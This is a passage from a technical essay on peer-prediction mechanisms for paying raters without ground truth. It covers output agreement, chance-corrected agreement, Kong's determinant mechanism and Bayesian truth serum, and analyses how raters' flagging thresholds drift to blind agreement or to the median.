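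The normal model satisfies single crossing because a higher signal always makes the peer less likely to report L. The condition also allows small reversals, as long as they don't change which report is better for the rater. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a well-written essay with some em-dashes. A rater may like it slightly more than another essay but be slightly less sure that a peer will mark it high, because the peer might suspect that a chatbot wrote it.

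In the normal model, G(τ) = Φ(τ/√6), which equals 1/2 only when τ = 0. The designer can therefore ask raters to split the items in half, but not in any other proportion.

Even a small departure from zero breaks the equilibrium. Suppose the designer announces a threshold of 0.1, so that raters flag 47% of items instead of 50%. With binary signals, a rater who saw H gives her peer a 65% chance of H, and one who saw L gives her peer a 69% chance of L, so honesty is comfortably best for both. Now take a rater with a real-valued signal of 0.11. She should report H, but she expects her peer's signal to be about 0.055, which is below the threshold. She gives the peer a 48.5% chance of reporting H, so L is her better report. (Frongillo and colleagues print 0.64 and 0.48 for the first and last of these figures, but their formulas give 0.648 and 0.485.)

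Her incentive to misreport is small, because switching to L raises her chance of a match by only three percentage points. A conscientious rater might ignore it or never notice it. But if some raters respond to the incentive, it grows for the others.

### How a small error grows

Under any fixed payment table in this model, the best response to a threshold is twice as far from the equilibrium as that threshold. The equilibrium here is zero, so the best response to a threshold of τ is 2τ.

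If a tenth of the raters switch to the best response in each round, the average threshold rises by 10% per round:

| Round | Threshold | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 32% |
| 30 | 1.74 | 11% |
| 40 | 4.53 | 0.07% |

The raters end up passing everything, but an operator who watched only the share of flags would see little wrong for the first ten rounds. If he had announced a threshold of −0.1 instead, they would have ended up flagging everything. If he announces 2.33, to flag the worst 5% of items, the first best response is already 4.65, at which a rater flags about one item in 2,000.

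Raters also earn more as their shared threshold drifts away from zero. Two raters who both use a threshold of zero match on two-thirds of items. At 2.33 they match on 92%, and in blind agreement they always match. Zero is the worst-paid threshold a crowd could share in this model. So raters have no collective reason to resist the drift, and an operator who treats rising agreement as a sign of quality will think the panel is improving.

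The drift does not depend on the exact shape of the bell curve. When signals are noisy, a rater's best guess of her peer's signal is shifted from her own towards more common signals. A marginal rater to the right of the peak therefore expects her peer's signal to be lower than hers, and prefers L. This pushes the threshold further to the right, where signals are rarer still. Roughly speaking, thresholds under output agreement move towards rarer signals, and a distribution with only one peak has no low point where they would settle.

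Frongillo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a rater with a very high signal thinks her peer's signal is probably lower, and a rater with a very low signal thinks it is probably higher. Then, under mild smoothness conditions, at least one finite equilibrium is unstable and both kinds of blind agreement are stable. In their numerical tests with skewed distributions, the skew moved the only finite equilibrium but didn't make it stable.

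### When the guarantee comes back

If the distribution of signals has two peaks, a threshold can settle in the valley between them. Suppose that harmless posts give signals around −1 and harmful posts around +1, that the two kinds are equally common, and that each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A rater who sees exactly 0 can't tell which kind of post she has, but one who sees 0.2 is 83% sure that the post is harmful, so she expects her peer's signal to be near +1.

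Errors in the threshold now shrink. If the crowd uses a threshold of 0.1, the best response is 0.006, and if it uses 0.5, the best response is 0.05. Any announced threshold between the two cluster centres drifts to zero and stays there, but a threshold beyond either centre still leads to blind agreement.

The clusters have to be reasonably distinct. With these centres, the stable threshold disappears once the noise has a standard deviation above about 1.14. But the clusters don't have to be the same size. If only 5% of posts are harmful and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, there is a stable threshold at 0.40, where raters flag 4.7% of posts. Agreement payments can therefore support rare flags if the rare items stand apart from the rest. They fail in the running example because the worst 5% of items there shade gradually into the ordinary ones.

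The designer still can't put the threshold wherever he wants. When signals form three well-separated clusters, at −2, 0 and 2, Frongillo and colleagues find two stable thresholds, at −1 and 1, so he can at least choose which gap between clusters the threshold falls in. But they point out that he can't control how signals cluster and often can't find out.

A similar guarantee returns if raters have a limited number of possible impressions. Frongillo and colleagues consider signals numbered 1 to m, where a higher signal always shifts a rater's beliefs about her peer upwards. A threshold between signals k and k + 1 is a strict equilibrium under exactly two conditions:

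- a rater who sees k thinks that the peer will more likely than not report L
- a rater who sees k + 1 thinks that the peer will more likely than not report H.

They prove that every such equilibrium is stable. If the threshold instead falls exactly on a signal, so that raters who see that signal choose their report at random, the equilibrium is unstable. Blind agreement is always stable.

With m = 2, these conditions are just the binary-signal conditions, which explains why the binary model looked safe. A rater in that model sees either L or H, and her belief about the peer is on one side of 1/2 after L and on the other after H, but never close to it. A small change in what other raters do therefore can't change her best report. This safety margin comes from assuming two signals, not from the payment rule.

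We can measure the margin by dividing the normal model's signals into equally common grades, with the threshold in the middle. Suppose some raters who see the grade just below the threshold start to report H. With two grades, these raters can make up as much as 12.5% of all raters before the others who see that grade want to report H too. The limit is about 6% with four grades and 0.25% with a hundred. As the grades become finer, the margin shrinks to nothing and we are back to the unstable threshold at zero.

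An odd number of grades is worse. The middle of the distribution then falls inside a grade, and unless raters' signals are fairly precise, the only equilibrium besides blind agreement is an unstable one in which raters who see the middle grade randomize their reports. So raters who privately think in terms of "bad", "borderline" and "fine" can drift into blind agreement, even though they have only three grades to turn into two reports.

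### What agreement elicits

Waggoner and Chen asked why output agreement works in practice despite having so little theoretical support. They answer that it elicits what the raters *commonly know*. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. They prove that for any question with a single correct answer for each state of belief, some agreement payments make it a strict equilibrium for both raters to give the answer that follows from their common knowledge alone.

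Paying for agreement suits the ESP Game, where both players can see that a picture shows a dog and can assume that the other sees it too. It works poorly with graded evidence. In the normal model, any signal for one rater is compatible with any signal for the other, so nothing about a particular item is common knowledge. The raters share only the prior, which is the same for every item, so answers based on it alone don't vary between items and produce blind agreement. If signals came in completely separate clusters, the item's cluster would be common knowledge, and raters could report it.

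The theorem doesn't guarantee that raters will find this equilibrium, and Waggoner and Chen give an example in which the raters don't. In a version of their example about flagging spam, 40% of posts are spam, 35% are harmless posts that look like spam, and 25% are plainly ordinary. Ann can tell only whether a post is spam. Bob can tell only whether it is plainly ordinary, so he can't distinguish spam from a harmless lookalike. Each earns 1 for agreeing with the other.

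If both are honest, Ann flags only spam, and Bob flags spam and lookalikes, because 53% of those posts are spam. But when Ann sees that a post isn't spam, there is a 58% chance that it is a lookalike, which Bob will flag, so she does better to flag it too. She therefore flags everything, and Bob's best response is to do the same. They now flag even ordinary posts, which both of them know to be harmless. This also differs from what they would do based on their common knowledge, which is to pass everything, since 60% of posts are not spam.

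Though Waggoner and Chen don't claim that people really reason this way, the example shows that agreement payments can go wrong even without rich information. Ann and Bob can each distinguish only two cases, but they divide the posts differently, and each has to guess what the other can see.

For numerical reports, they prove that this kind of reasoning does lead to the common-knowledge answer if payments fall with the squared distance between two reports. In the normal model, a rater with signal x does best to report x/2 if her peer honestly reports signal x′, x/4 if the peer reports x′/2, and so on down to zero. Everyone then reports the average item's score for every item, which is correct given what the raters commonly know but useless for telling items apart.

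Waggoner and Chen prove that a payment rule can make honest reporting strictly best in every setting only if the payments depend on how the raters' information is distributed. Their proof considers an expert whose peers all see the same thing whatever the truth is. The peers' reports don't vary with what she sees, so a report that pays her best in one case pays her best in all of them. To avoid this limit, a designer has to learn something about the distribution or rule out some distributions in advance. A designer who keeps output agreement can instead choose raters who share more knowledge. Waggoner and Chen note that a panel of experts could agree on answers that are common knowledge only among experts.

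### Learning from payments

Raters needn't reason about each other at all to reach blind agreement. They may simply copy whatever seems to pay. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, modelled this with a tool from evolutionary biology. They divided a large population among a few fixed strategies, such as "tell the truth", "always report 0" and "always report 1". The share xₖ of raters who use strategy k then changes at the rate

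ẋₖ = xₖ (U(k, x) − A(x))

where U(k, x) is the strategy's expected payment against the current population and A(x) is the average payment. Strategies that pay better than average spread, and the others decline. The set of starting populations that end up entirely truthful is the *basin of attraction* of truthfulness. A large basin means that honesty can survive a poor start.

In one of their examples, items are equally likely to be good or bad. A good item gives the signal 1 with probability 0.9, and a bad one gives the signal 0 with probability 0.8. The binary conditions hold easily, since a rater who sees either signal thinks there is more than a 70% chance that the peer saw the same. Yet populations that began with a truthful majority could end in blind agreement. Always reporting 1 pays better than telling the truth once 31% of raters do it and the rest are truthful.

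Shnayder and colleagues then used 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses to fit a model of signals to each of 104 questions, which had two to five possible grades. For each question they simulated 100 random starting populations. Output agreement and the original peer-prediction method both did poorly, while truthfulness was much more robust under some newer rules that compare reports across several items.

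The authors had only the students' reports, so they fitted their models by treating the reports as signals, a weakness they acknowledge. This also builds in the usual assumption that there are exactly as many signals as grades. Simulated raters therefore cannot move a threshold slightly, and truthfulness keeps a basin of attraction of some size whenever it is a strict equilibrium. With real-valued signals in the normal model, truthfulness has essentially no basin under output agreement, because every starting threshold other than exactly zero leads away from it. The simulations therefore probably overstate how well output agreement sustains truthfulness.

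### Do paid people drift into blind agreement?

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), tested this with 1,988 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The players acted as children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, the group visited a house equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at a type A house and 70% at a type B house, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet from the house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player according to what that player and the others claimed.

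The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules. They stayed in the same group throughout and couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received a fixed dollar plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

One treatment used plain output agreement, which paid each player in a group of three $1.50 for matching a randomly chosen member of the group and $0.10 otherwise. The binary conditions held, since the chance that another player had the same candy was 59% for a player with M&M's and 66% for a player with gummy bears. Honest players would have earned an average of $0.98 a round. By the end, all three players were claiming gummy bears every time in 36% of games, and players had settled on honest reporting in fewer than 4%.

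Gao and colleagues also tried a version in which agreeing on M&M's paid more than agreeing on gummy bears, and two more complicated rules for groups of four. One of the group rules removed the equilibria in which all players make the same claim, and the other made those equilibria pay poorly. In a fifth treatment, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

| Payment rule | Games ending in blind agreement | Games ending in honesty |
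|---|---|---|
| Agreement, M&M's pay more | 46% (all M&M's) | about 5% |
| Agreement, equal pay | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Identical claims not an equilibrium | under 5% (three claim one sweet, one the other) | none |
| Identical claims pay badly | under 2% | none |
| Constant pay, playing alone | not applicable | two-thirds of players always honest |

The paper infers each player's strategy by fitting a statistical model that allows for occasional switches and mistakes. A simpler count of how long players' claims had matched each strategy gave almost the same results.

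In the equal-pay treatment, both kinds of blind agreement paid the same, but nearly all the players who began honestly and then switched went to "always gummy bears". Many explained afterwards that they had done so on purpose. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of all sweets. The incentives also favoured this switch. If some of a player's possible peers always claim gummy bears and the rest are honest, a player holding M&M's should claim gummy bears too once the first group makes up 15% of the total. The corresponding threshold for switching to "always M&M's" is 25%.

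This also suggests that the small groups made matters worse. Each player had only two possible peers, so a single peer who always claimed gummy bears made up half of them, far more than the 15% needed. In a large panel with changing partners, one such rater would hardly matter. Gao and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest reshuffling the players every round in future experiments.

Players on constant pay were alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they had neither a reason to coordinate nor a way to do it. Comparing them with the other players therefore can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of seeing what others say. Honest reporting also took almost no effort, because players only had to name the sweet on the screen. Operators often introduce payments because careful reviewing takes effort, and the experiment doesn't test whether agreement payments would encourage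 that effort.

It doesn't test threshold drift either, because the signals were binary and no player was ever close to a threshold. Blind agreement still spread, although in theory honesty should survive small disturbances in that setting. Graded evidence would remove that protection, but raters might find its first effects harder to notice, since only those with borderline items gain by misreporting.

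Shnayder and colleagues describe a more promising result from an experiment by Faltings, Pu and Tran (2014), in which simple payments of this general kind encouraged effort and workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. They suggest that the large number of possible answers made coordination harder. Raters who can say only yes or no don't have that obstacle. If one verdict is much more common than the other, as when 95% of items deserve a pass, raters can guess which one to repeat without talking to each other.

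## Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

If 95% of items deserve a pass, raters who pass everything without looking always agree with each other. An operator can remove the reward for this by paying only for agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) introduced the first payment rule of this kind in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. They worried less about lying than about laziness, such as a worker who marks every image clean without opening any.

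Their rule needs three items. The rater and the peer both judge the first, and the rater earns 1 if their reports match. The operator then compares the rater's report on a second item with the peer's report on a third, and deducts 1 if those match. Raters must not know which items count towards the deduction. Frongillo and colleagues analyse a simpler variant that pays the same on average, in which the deduction also depends on the rater's report on the first item:

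payment = 1[match with the peer on the same item] − 1[match with the peer's report on an unrelated item]

Suppose a rater passes everything and her peer flags 5% of items. She matches the peer on 95% of shared items and 95% of unrelated ones, so she earns nothing on average. Flagging at random, whatever the rate, also earns nothing on average, because reports that ignore the item match the peer's equally often on shared and unrelated items.

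### The guarantee for two signals

Suppose first that raters see only H or L and that the peer is honest. A rater who saw H expects Pr(H|H) − Pr(H) if she reports H, and the negative of that, Pr(L|H) − Pr(L), if she reports L. Honesty is therefore strictly best for her whenever seeing H raises the probability that the peer reports H. When that holds, seeing L also raises the probability that the peer reports L, so honesty is strictly best after L too.

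This condition is much easier to satisfy than the one for plain agreement payments. In the 5% example, a rater with "H" thinks her peer has a 24% chance of flagging. That was too low for her to flag under plain agreement payments, but it is far above 5%, so she now does best to flag. In the normal model, the binary guarantee holds for every finite threshold.

Shnayder and colleagues also give a short proof that no other pair of strategies pays more than honest reporting. For each combination of two signals, take the chance that it occurs on a shared item and subtract the chance that it occurs on two unrelated items. The difference is positive for two Hs or two Ls and negative for mixed pairs. The raters' strategies determine which combinations lead to matching reports, and their average payment is the sum of the differences for those combinations. Honest raters collect both positive differences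 and neither negative one. Raters can otherwise do as well only if both swap the labels.

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's own model, each item really is H or L, and a rater who makes an effort judges it correctly with some probability p above 1/2. A rater who doesn't bother is right half the time. Their formula for the average payment to two honest raters simplifies to

2 · Pr(H) · Pr(L) · (2p − 1)(2p′ − 1)

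where p′ is the peer's accuracy. If both are right 80% of the time and the two types are equally common, each earns 0.18 per item. If only 5% of items are H, each earns 0.034, so an operator who wants the same effort has to raise the payments about fivefold.

Blind agreement is still an equilibrium, because a rater whose peers ignore the items earns zero whatever she does. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters are enough to eliminate it. If every rater has some chance of being compared with somebody who works hard and reports honestly, effort is worthwhile. The operator doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

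### The condition G(τ) = F(τ)

Now let signals be real numbers, and suppose that everyone else uses the threshold τ. The peer reports L on a random item with probability F(τ), and on this item with probability P(τ; x) in the eyes of a rater with signal x. If she reports L, she therefore expects

P(τ; x) − F(τ)

and if she reports H, she expects the negative of this. She should report L when P(τ; x) is above F(τ), and H when it is below.

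From here the proof runs as it did for plain agreement payments, with F(τ) in place of 1/2. If P(τ; x) changes continuously with x, it must equal F(τ) exactly at the threshold. The marginal rater's belief is G(τ), which gives Frongillo and colleagues' condition

G(τ) = F(τ)

The converse again needs single crossing, now through F(τ).

The marginal rater must think her peer is exactly as likely to flag this item as a randomly chosen one. The cut-off belief is therefore the share of items that the crowd flags, whereas under plain agreement payments it was always 1/2.

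The designer can't change this by paying more for some matches than for others. Suppose a rater gains A for matching a peer's H and B for matching a peer's L. Let q again be her probability that the peer reports H on this item, and π the crowd's flag rate. After the deduction, her advantage from reporting H is (q − π)(A + B), so she prefers H whenever q is above π, whatever A and B are.

### Everyone drifts to the median

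In the normal model, G(τ) = Φ(τ/√6) and F(τ) = Φ(τ/√2). These are equal only at τ = 0, where raters flag half of all items. This holds for any amount of noise, because F always rises more steeply than G.

Suppose the designer announces 2.33, to flag the worst 5%. The marginal rater's 17% is well above the crowd's 5%, so she strictly prefers to flag. So do many raters with much milder evidence. Even a rater with a signal of 1 gives her peer a 7% chance of flagging. The best response solves P(τ; x) = F(τ), which gives

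x = 2(1 − √0.75) τ ≈ 0.27τ

or 0.62 for a crowd at 2.33. A rater who uses it flags 33% of items and earns an average of 0.042 per item, compared with 0.019 for following the instructions.

Under the adjustment process, the threshold shrinks towards zero:

| Time | Threshold | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 48% |

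One unit of time here is roughly ten rounds, with a tenth of the raters switching in each round. A designer who asked for flags on 95% of items would see the same drift in the opposite direction.

An equilibrium is stable if G − F is decreasing there. To the left of such a point, G is above F, so the marginal rater prefers L and the threshold rises. To the right, she prefers H and the threshold falls. Frongillo and colleagues get this right in their proof, but their main text requires G − F to be increasing, and their formal theorem calls the equilibrium stable in both cases. The normal model confirms the decreasing condition, since G − F decreases at zero and the threshold moves to zero from any finite starting value.

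This is the reverse of plain agreement payments, where zero was the one threshold that raters moved away from. Zero has also gone from the worst-paid threshold that a crowd could share to the best-paid. Raters who all use the median as their threshold earn 0.167 per item, nearly nine times what they earn at 2.33. If the whole crowd moves its threshold slightly, everyone's average payment changes at the rate 4f(τ)[G(τ) − F(τ)], where f is the density of signals. The threshold therefore always moves in the direction that raises everyone's pay.

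If the designer deducts only 0.73 for a coincidental match instead of 1, his preferred threshold of 2.33 becomes an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Raters with thresholds below 2.33 still drift to the median, and those with thresholds above it drift to passing everything.

Including trusted raters doesn't keep the others at the instructed threshold either. If half of the peers always flag at 2.33, as instructed, and the rest follow their incentives, the second group settles at a threshold of about 0.15 and flags 46% of items. The trusted raters flag so rarely that being compared with them barely changes anybody's payment.

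The adjustment process ignores how much money is at stake, which matters for the more hopeful half of the result. If a crowd has come to flag one item in 2,000, the equation predicts a quick return to the median. But the best response to that crowd earns less than a thousandth of the payment for one match, so real raters might not notice.

### Grades, skewed signals and clusters

The threshold can also move to the median when raters see discrete grades instead of continuous evidence. Frongillo and colleagues find that if raters privately use an even number of equally common grades, the only stable threshold is in the middle, unless the raters are very accurate. Suppose there are four grades and the designer wants raters to flag only the worst. Raters who see the second-worst grade think their peer has about a 28% chance of flagging, which is above the base rate of 25%, so they flag too.

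An odd number of grades gives the designer a little choice about where to divide H from L. With three grades, raters can treat the middle one as either H or L, and both arrangements are stable. Under plain agreement payments, these raters would drift into blind agreement if their signals were noisier than in the running example.

When Frongillo and colleagues replaced the shared component with a skewed distribution, they still found only one finite equilibrium threshold, but it shifted towards the longer tail. It was stable under this rule and unstable under plain agreement. They also prove more generally that if a very low signal makes a low signal from the peer more likely than usual, and a very high signal does the same for a high one, then at least one finite threshold is stable and blind agreement is unstable.

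Clusters matter more. In the earlier example, harmless posts give signals around −1 and harmful ones around +1, with a noise of 0.5, and 5% of posts are harmful. The marginal rater's belief about the peer can equal the base rate only if her evidence leaves the chance of harm at 5%, which happens at a signal of 0, midway between the clusters. Raters therefore flag any post whose evidence points even slightly towards harm, including posts that are still very probably harmless.

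With clusters this distinct, the result is tolerable. Raters flag 7% of posts, and about three in ten of those are harmless. If the noise doubles to 1, they flag 19% of posts, and nearly four-fifths of those are harmless. At the lower noise level, the threshold would have to be 0.37 for H to have its natural meaning, "more likely harmful than not." Plain agreement payments have a stable equilibrium at 0.40, so in this case they come closer to that meaning than payments that subtract chance agreement, as long as raters start near 0.40.

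With two clusters there is one stable threshold, but with three there can be two. Frongillo and colleagues find that with equally common clusters at −2, 0 and 2, the threshold at zero becomes unstable once the noise is small enough, and stable thresholds appear on either side of it, near −1 and 1. At a noise of 0.5 they are at about ±0.91. The designer can then have either a third or two-thirds of items flagged by choosing which side of zero to start on, but he can't put the threshold anywhere else.

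### Kong's determinant mechanism

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) offers a stronger guarantee. Its mechanism is *dominantly truthful*, meaning that honesty maximizes a rater's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. If at least one suitable peer is honest, honesty also earns a strictly higher expected payment than any strategy except relabeling the answers. Earlier mechanisms achieved this only with infinitely many items, whereas Kong's needs four for yes-or-no questions.

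The operator splits the four items into two pairs. For each pair, he makes a two-by-two table that counts how often the rater and the peer gave each combination of reports, and takes its determinant (the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two). With only two items, this has a simple meaning:

- It is 1 if both raters flagged the same one of the two items and passed the other.
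- It is −1 if they flagged opposite ones.
- It is 0 if either rater gave both items the same report.

The payment is the product of the two determinants. Raters who always disagree earn as much as raters who always agree, because disagreement flips the sign of both determinants and leaves their product unchanged.

The determinant for one pair averages twice the *covariance* of the two raters' flags, which is the chance that both flag an item minus the chance that both would if their flags were independent. The two pairs are independent, so the average payment is four times the square of the covariance. Kong calls the underlying measure *determinant mutual information*, or DMI.

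With two signals, the proof that truthfulness is dominant is short. Suppose a rater reports H with probability a after seeing H and with probability b after seeing L. Compared with honesty, this multiplies her covariance with a peer by a − b, whatever the peer does. Her payment is multiplied by (a − b)², which reaches its maximum of 1 only if she is honest or always swaps the labels. The operator doesn't need to know the signal distribution. The raters don't need to share a prior either, an assumption that Qiu and colleagues called the biggest barrier to practical use. But each rater has to regard all items as alike in advance and apply the same strategy to each.

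The argument shows that a rater can't gain by misreporting a verdict of H or L. With real-valued signals, the deviation that matters is moving the threshold between H and L, which the argument doesn't cover. A rater who moves her threshold bases a different verdict on evidence that the binary model assumes she doesn't have.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment averages twice the covariance, and DMI's averages four times its square. Where the covariance is positive, a threshold that maximizes one payment also maximizes the other, so the finite threshold equilibria again satisfy G(τ) = F(τ) and have the same stability. The best response to a threshold of 2.33 is still 0.62. Switching to 0.62 raises a rater's covariance with her peers from about 0.010 to 0.021, which more than quadruples her DMI payment. So although DMI is "dominantly truthful", it doesn't prevent the drift to 50% flags when a designer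 wants 5%.

### Choosing four reports together

Frongillo and colleagues prove the DMI result only for raters who pick one threshold and apply it to every item. But a student grading four essays may well look at all of them before marking any, perhaps to avoid failing everyone.

Their example uses the equilibrium threshold, zero. A rater sees the signals 10, −10, −10 and −1, and the operator pairs the first two items and the last two. The prescribed reports are H, L, L, L, which always earn zero because the second pair contains two Ls. Suppose she reports H, L, L, H instead. The peer will almost surely report H, L, L on the first three items. She then earns 1 if the peer reports H on the fourth item and still earns zero if the peer reports L.

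Given her signal of −1, the peer's signal has mean −0.5 and variance 1.5, so the chance of an H is

1 − Φ(0.5/√1.5) ≈ 0.34

Frongillo and colleagues print 0.28, which results from using a variance of 0.75. The correction makes the deviation more attractive.

The operator could hide which items form a pair, but this only reduces the gain. If all three pairings are equally likely, reporting H, L, L, H earns 0.23 on average, while a single H among four reports still earns zero under every pairing. Against peers who use any fixed threshold, no strategy beats flagging the two most worrying of the four items, however good or bad the batch is. The payment therefore rewards raters for ranking the items instead of judging each one, as in the similar exercise that Chen and colleagues set deliberately.

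In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) proves that with binary signals, honesty remains a best reply even for a rater who chooses all her reports together, if each peer applies the same rule to every item. A rater who sees H, L, L, L can also change her last L to an H in that model. But she has no reason to think the peer is more likely to flag the fourth item than the third, so her gains and losses cancel exactly. The real-valued signals −10 and −1 give her such a reason, so her gains and losses no longer cancel.

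The condition on peers is essential. If a peer writes H, L, H, L without looking at the items, a rater who copies the pattern earns 1 every time. In Frongillo's example, two honest raters who always see the same signal average 1/4, so raters who coordinate this way earn four times as much as honest ones. Kong's mechanism shows each rater the items in a separate random order, which prevents raters from coordinating on positions in the list but doesn't prevent a rater from comparing her own four items.

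### Is a median split good enough?

Frongillo and colleagues regard these rules as an improvement on plain agreement payments, and in the normal model they clearly are. Raters end up giving informative reports whatever finite threshold they start from, and the designer doesn't have to know the distribution. That may be enough for an operator who mainly wants raters to pay attention. The operator might also hope to use the results for ranking, where the exact threshold seems less important.

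Kong proves that if at least three raters are informative, differences in their expected DMI scores are proportional to differences in the quality of their reports, measured against a truth that nobody has observed. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) introduces the term *measurement integrity* for this kind of property, which means that payments reliably place raters on a scale of report quality. This goal is different from truthfulness and may be more useful to somebody choosing between AI judges.

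Kong's theorem assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. This fails in the normal model if the true answer is only whether an item is among the worst 5%, because raters also agree about how bad items are within each group. Suppose the other raters have drifted to splitting items at the median, while one rater keeps to the announced 5% cutoff. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, she earns 0.038 per item, while equally perceptive colleagues earn 0.167. A rater with nearly six times as much noise could match her pay by splitting at the median. Her score would be among the worst on the panel even though she alone followed the instructions. The scores are a fair comparison of raters only if everybody uses the same cutoff.

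Ranking items works better, if several raters see each one. In the running example, a crowd that splits at the median flags worse items more often, so the operator can count flags and choose a cutoff afterwards. An item's number of flags from n raters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, so he needs 19 raters per item to single out 5% of items by unanimous vote. Votes at the median are also inefficient for finding extreme items. Near the 5% cutoff, a rater who used a threshold of 2.33 would provide about 2.4 times as much information about an item, as measured by Fisher information.

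With one rater per item, a median split can still serve as a first filter. It lets the operator set aside half of the queue while losing only 2.5% of the items in the worst 5%, again judged by the component that all raters share. But he can't act on the flags directly, because the split flags half of all items and only about one in ten of those is in the worst 5%.

The meaning of a flag also changes from one month to the next. If every post on a website became more harmful by the same amount, the median would move with them, and raters who followed their incentives would go back to flagging half of the posts. The operator couldn't tell from the flag rate whether the website had become better or worse.

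## Asking raters to predict what others will say

The original peer-prediction method needs an operator who already knows how signals are distributed. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed getting that knowledge from the raters themselves. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for an answer and a forecast of how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

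*"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Respondents predicted that 77% would answer "yes" and 23% "no", but the actual shares were 67% and 33%, so "no" earns the higher score. "No" is also correct, and people who know that the capital is Harrisburg tend to expect many others to get it wrong.

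Write x̄ₖ for the share of people who give answer k, and ȳₖ for the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. A person who answers k and forecasts the shares y receives

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The first part is the *information score*, which rewards surprisingly common answers. The second part rewards accurate forecasts.

### Why the proof needs a crowd

The information score works because an answer is a forecast in disguise. Let ω be the true distribution of signals in the population, and take a peer who saw j and honestly forecast the chance of k. By Bayes' rule,

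ωₖ / Pr(k|j) = p(ω | k, j) / p(ω | j)

The left side measures how much more common k is than the peer forecast. The right side measures how much likelier the true distribution looks to someone who saw k as well as j. The logarithm of the right side is therefore a logarithmic score for a forecast of ω, minus a term the rater can't affect. If she reports the signal she saw, that forecast matches her belief.

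This argument uses ω itself, which the operator can work out from the answers only if there are very many of them. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014; first published in 2012) gives an example of what can happen with fewer answers. In it, 70% of products are good, and a rater sees H with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.1 if it is bad. She therefore estimates the chance that a peer will see H at 76% if she saw H herself and 34% if she saw L.

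With three raters, Prelec's small-sample formula compares one other rater's verdict with that rater's forecast. It smooths the verdict, so a single H counts as a two-thirds share. But a rater who reports H has forecast a 76% share, so H looks less common than predicted. A rater who saw H expects a score of −0.45 if she is honest and 0.30 if she lies.

In a very large crowd, her information score would average 0.13 for H and −0.33 for L. (Witkowski and Parkes print 0.19 and −0.24 because they use her average expectation of the share of H reports, although the actual share will be either 80% or 10%. The conclusion is the same.) Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, puts the minimum at 16 respondents, but Witkowski and Parkes point out that the number depends on the prior, which the operator doesn't know.

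### A version for three raters

Their *robust Bayesian truth serum* asks for the same two reports: a verdict, and a forecast y of the probability that another rater reports H. The operator then picks two other raters. One is the *reference rater*, whose forecast is y_ref, and the other is the peer, whose verdict both parts of the payment try to predict. He turns the first rater's verdict into a *shadow forecast* by shifting the reference rater's forecast:

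- y′ = y_ref + δ if she reports H
- y′ = y_ref − δ if she reports L

The shift δ is y_ref or 1 − y_ref, whichever is smaller, which keeps the shadow forecast between 0 and 1. With S for the Brier score, the payment is

S(y′, peer's verdict) + S(y, peer's verdict)

The proof for binary signals has four steps:

1. The rater's own forecast affects only the second term. The Brier score is proper, so she does best to state what she believes.
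2. Her verdict affects only the first term. On average, the Brier score pays more for whichever shadow forecast is nearer to her belief, and the two options are equally far from y_ref. H is therefore better if her belief is above y_ref, and L is better if it is below. The reference rater's forecast acts as the cut-off belief.
3. Suppose the reference rater saw H and so forecast 76%. Someone who knew that signal and had also seen H herself would put the peer's chance of H at about 80%. If she had seen L, she would put it at 66%. The forecast lies between the two, so H is the better report after H, and L after L.
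4. If the reference rater saw L, the forecast of 34% again lies between the two possible beliefs. The rater doesn't know which case applies, but honesty is best in both.

In the example where the original Bayesian Truth Serum failed, a rater who saw H now expects an information score of 0.79 for reporting H and 0.66 for reporting L. The proof requires only three raters and a common prior, which the operator doesn't have to know.

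### The condition G(τ) = Q(τ)

One of the assumptions Prelec lists for truth serums is that the possible signals are "1:1 with answers to a multiple-choice question". Step 3 relies on this because the reference rater's forecast must fall in a gap between two beliefs, and real-valued signals leave no gap.

Each rater still does best to forecast her real probability that a peer reports H, whatever rule the peers use to turn evidence into verdicts, so only the analysis of the verdict has to be redone.

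Frongillo and colleagues do this for a slightly simpler payment, in which the operator chooses a fixed shift δ. If the reference rater's forecast is p, the difference between the Brier scores for reporting H and L is

S(p + δ) − S(p − δ) = 4δ(1[peer reports H] − p)

A rater should therefore report H if she thinks an H from the peer is more likely than she expects the reference rater to think. At a threshold equilibrium, the marginal rater must be indifferent. Define

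Q(τ) = E[P(τ; X′) | X = τ]

This is what the marginal rater expects another rater to believe about the chance of an L. If beliefs change continuously with the signal, a finite threshold can be an equilibrium only if

G(τ) = Q(τ)

The converse again requires single crossing, which here means that the gap between a rater's own belief and the belief she expects of others changes sign only once as her signal rises.

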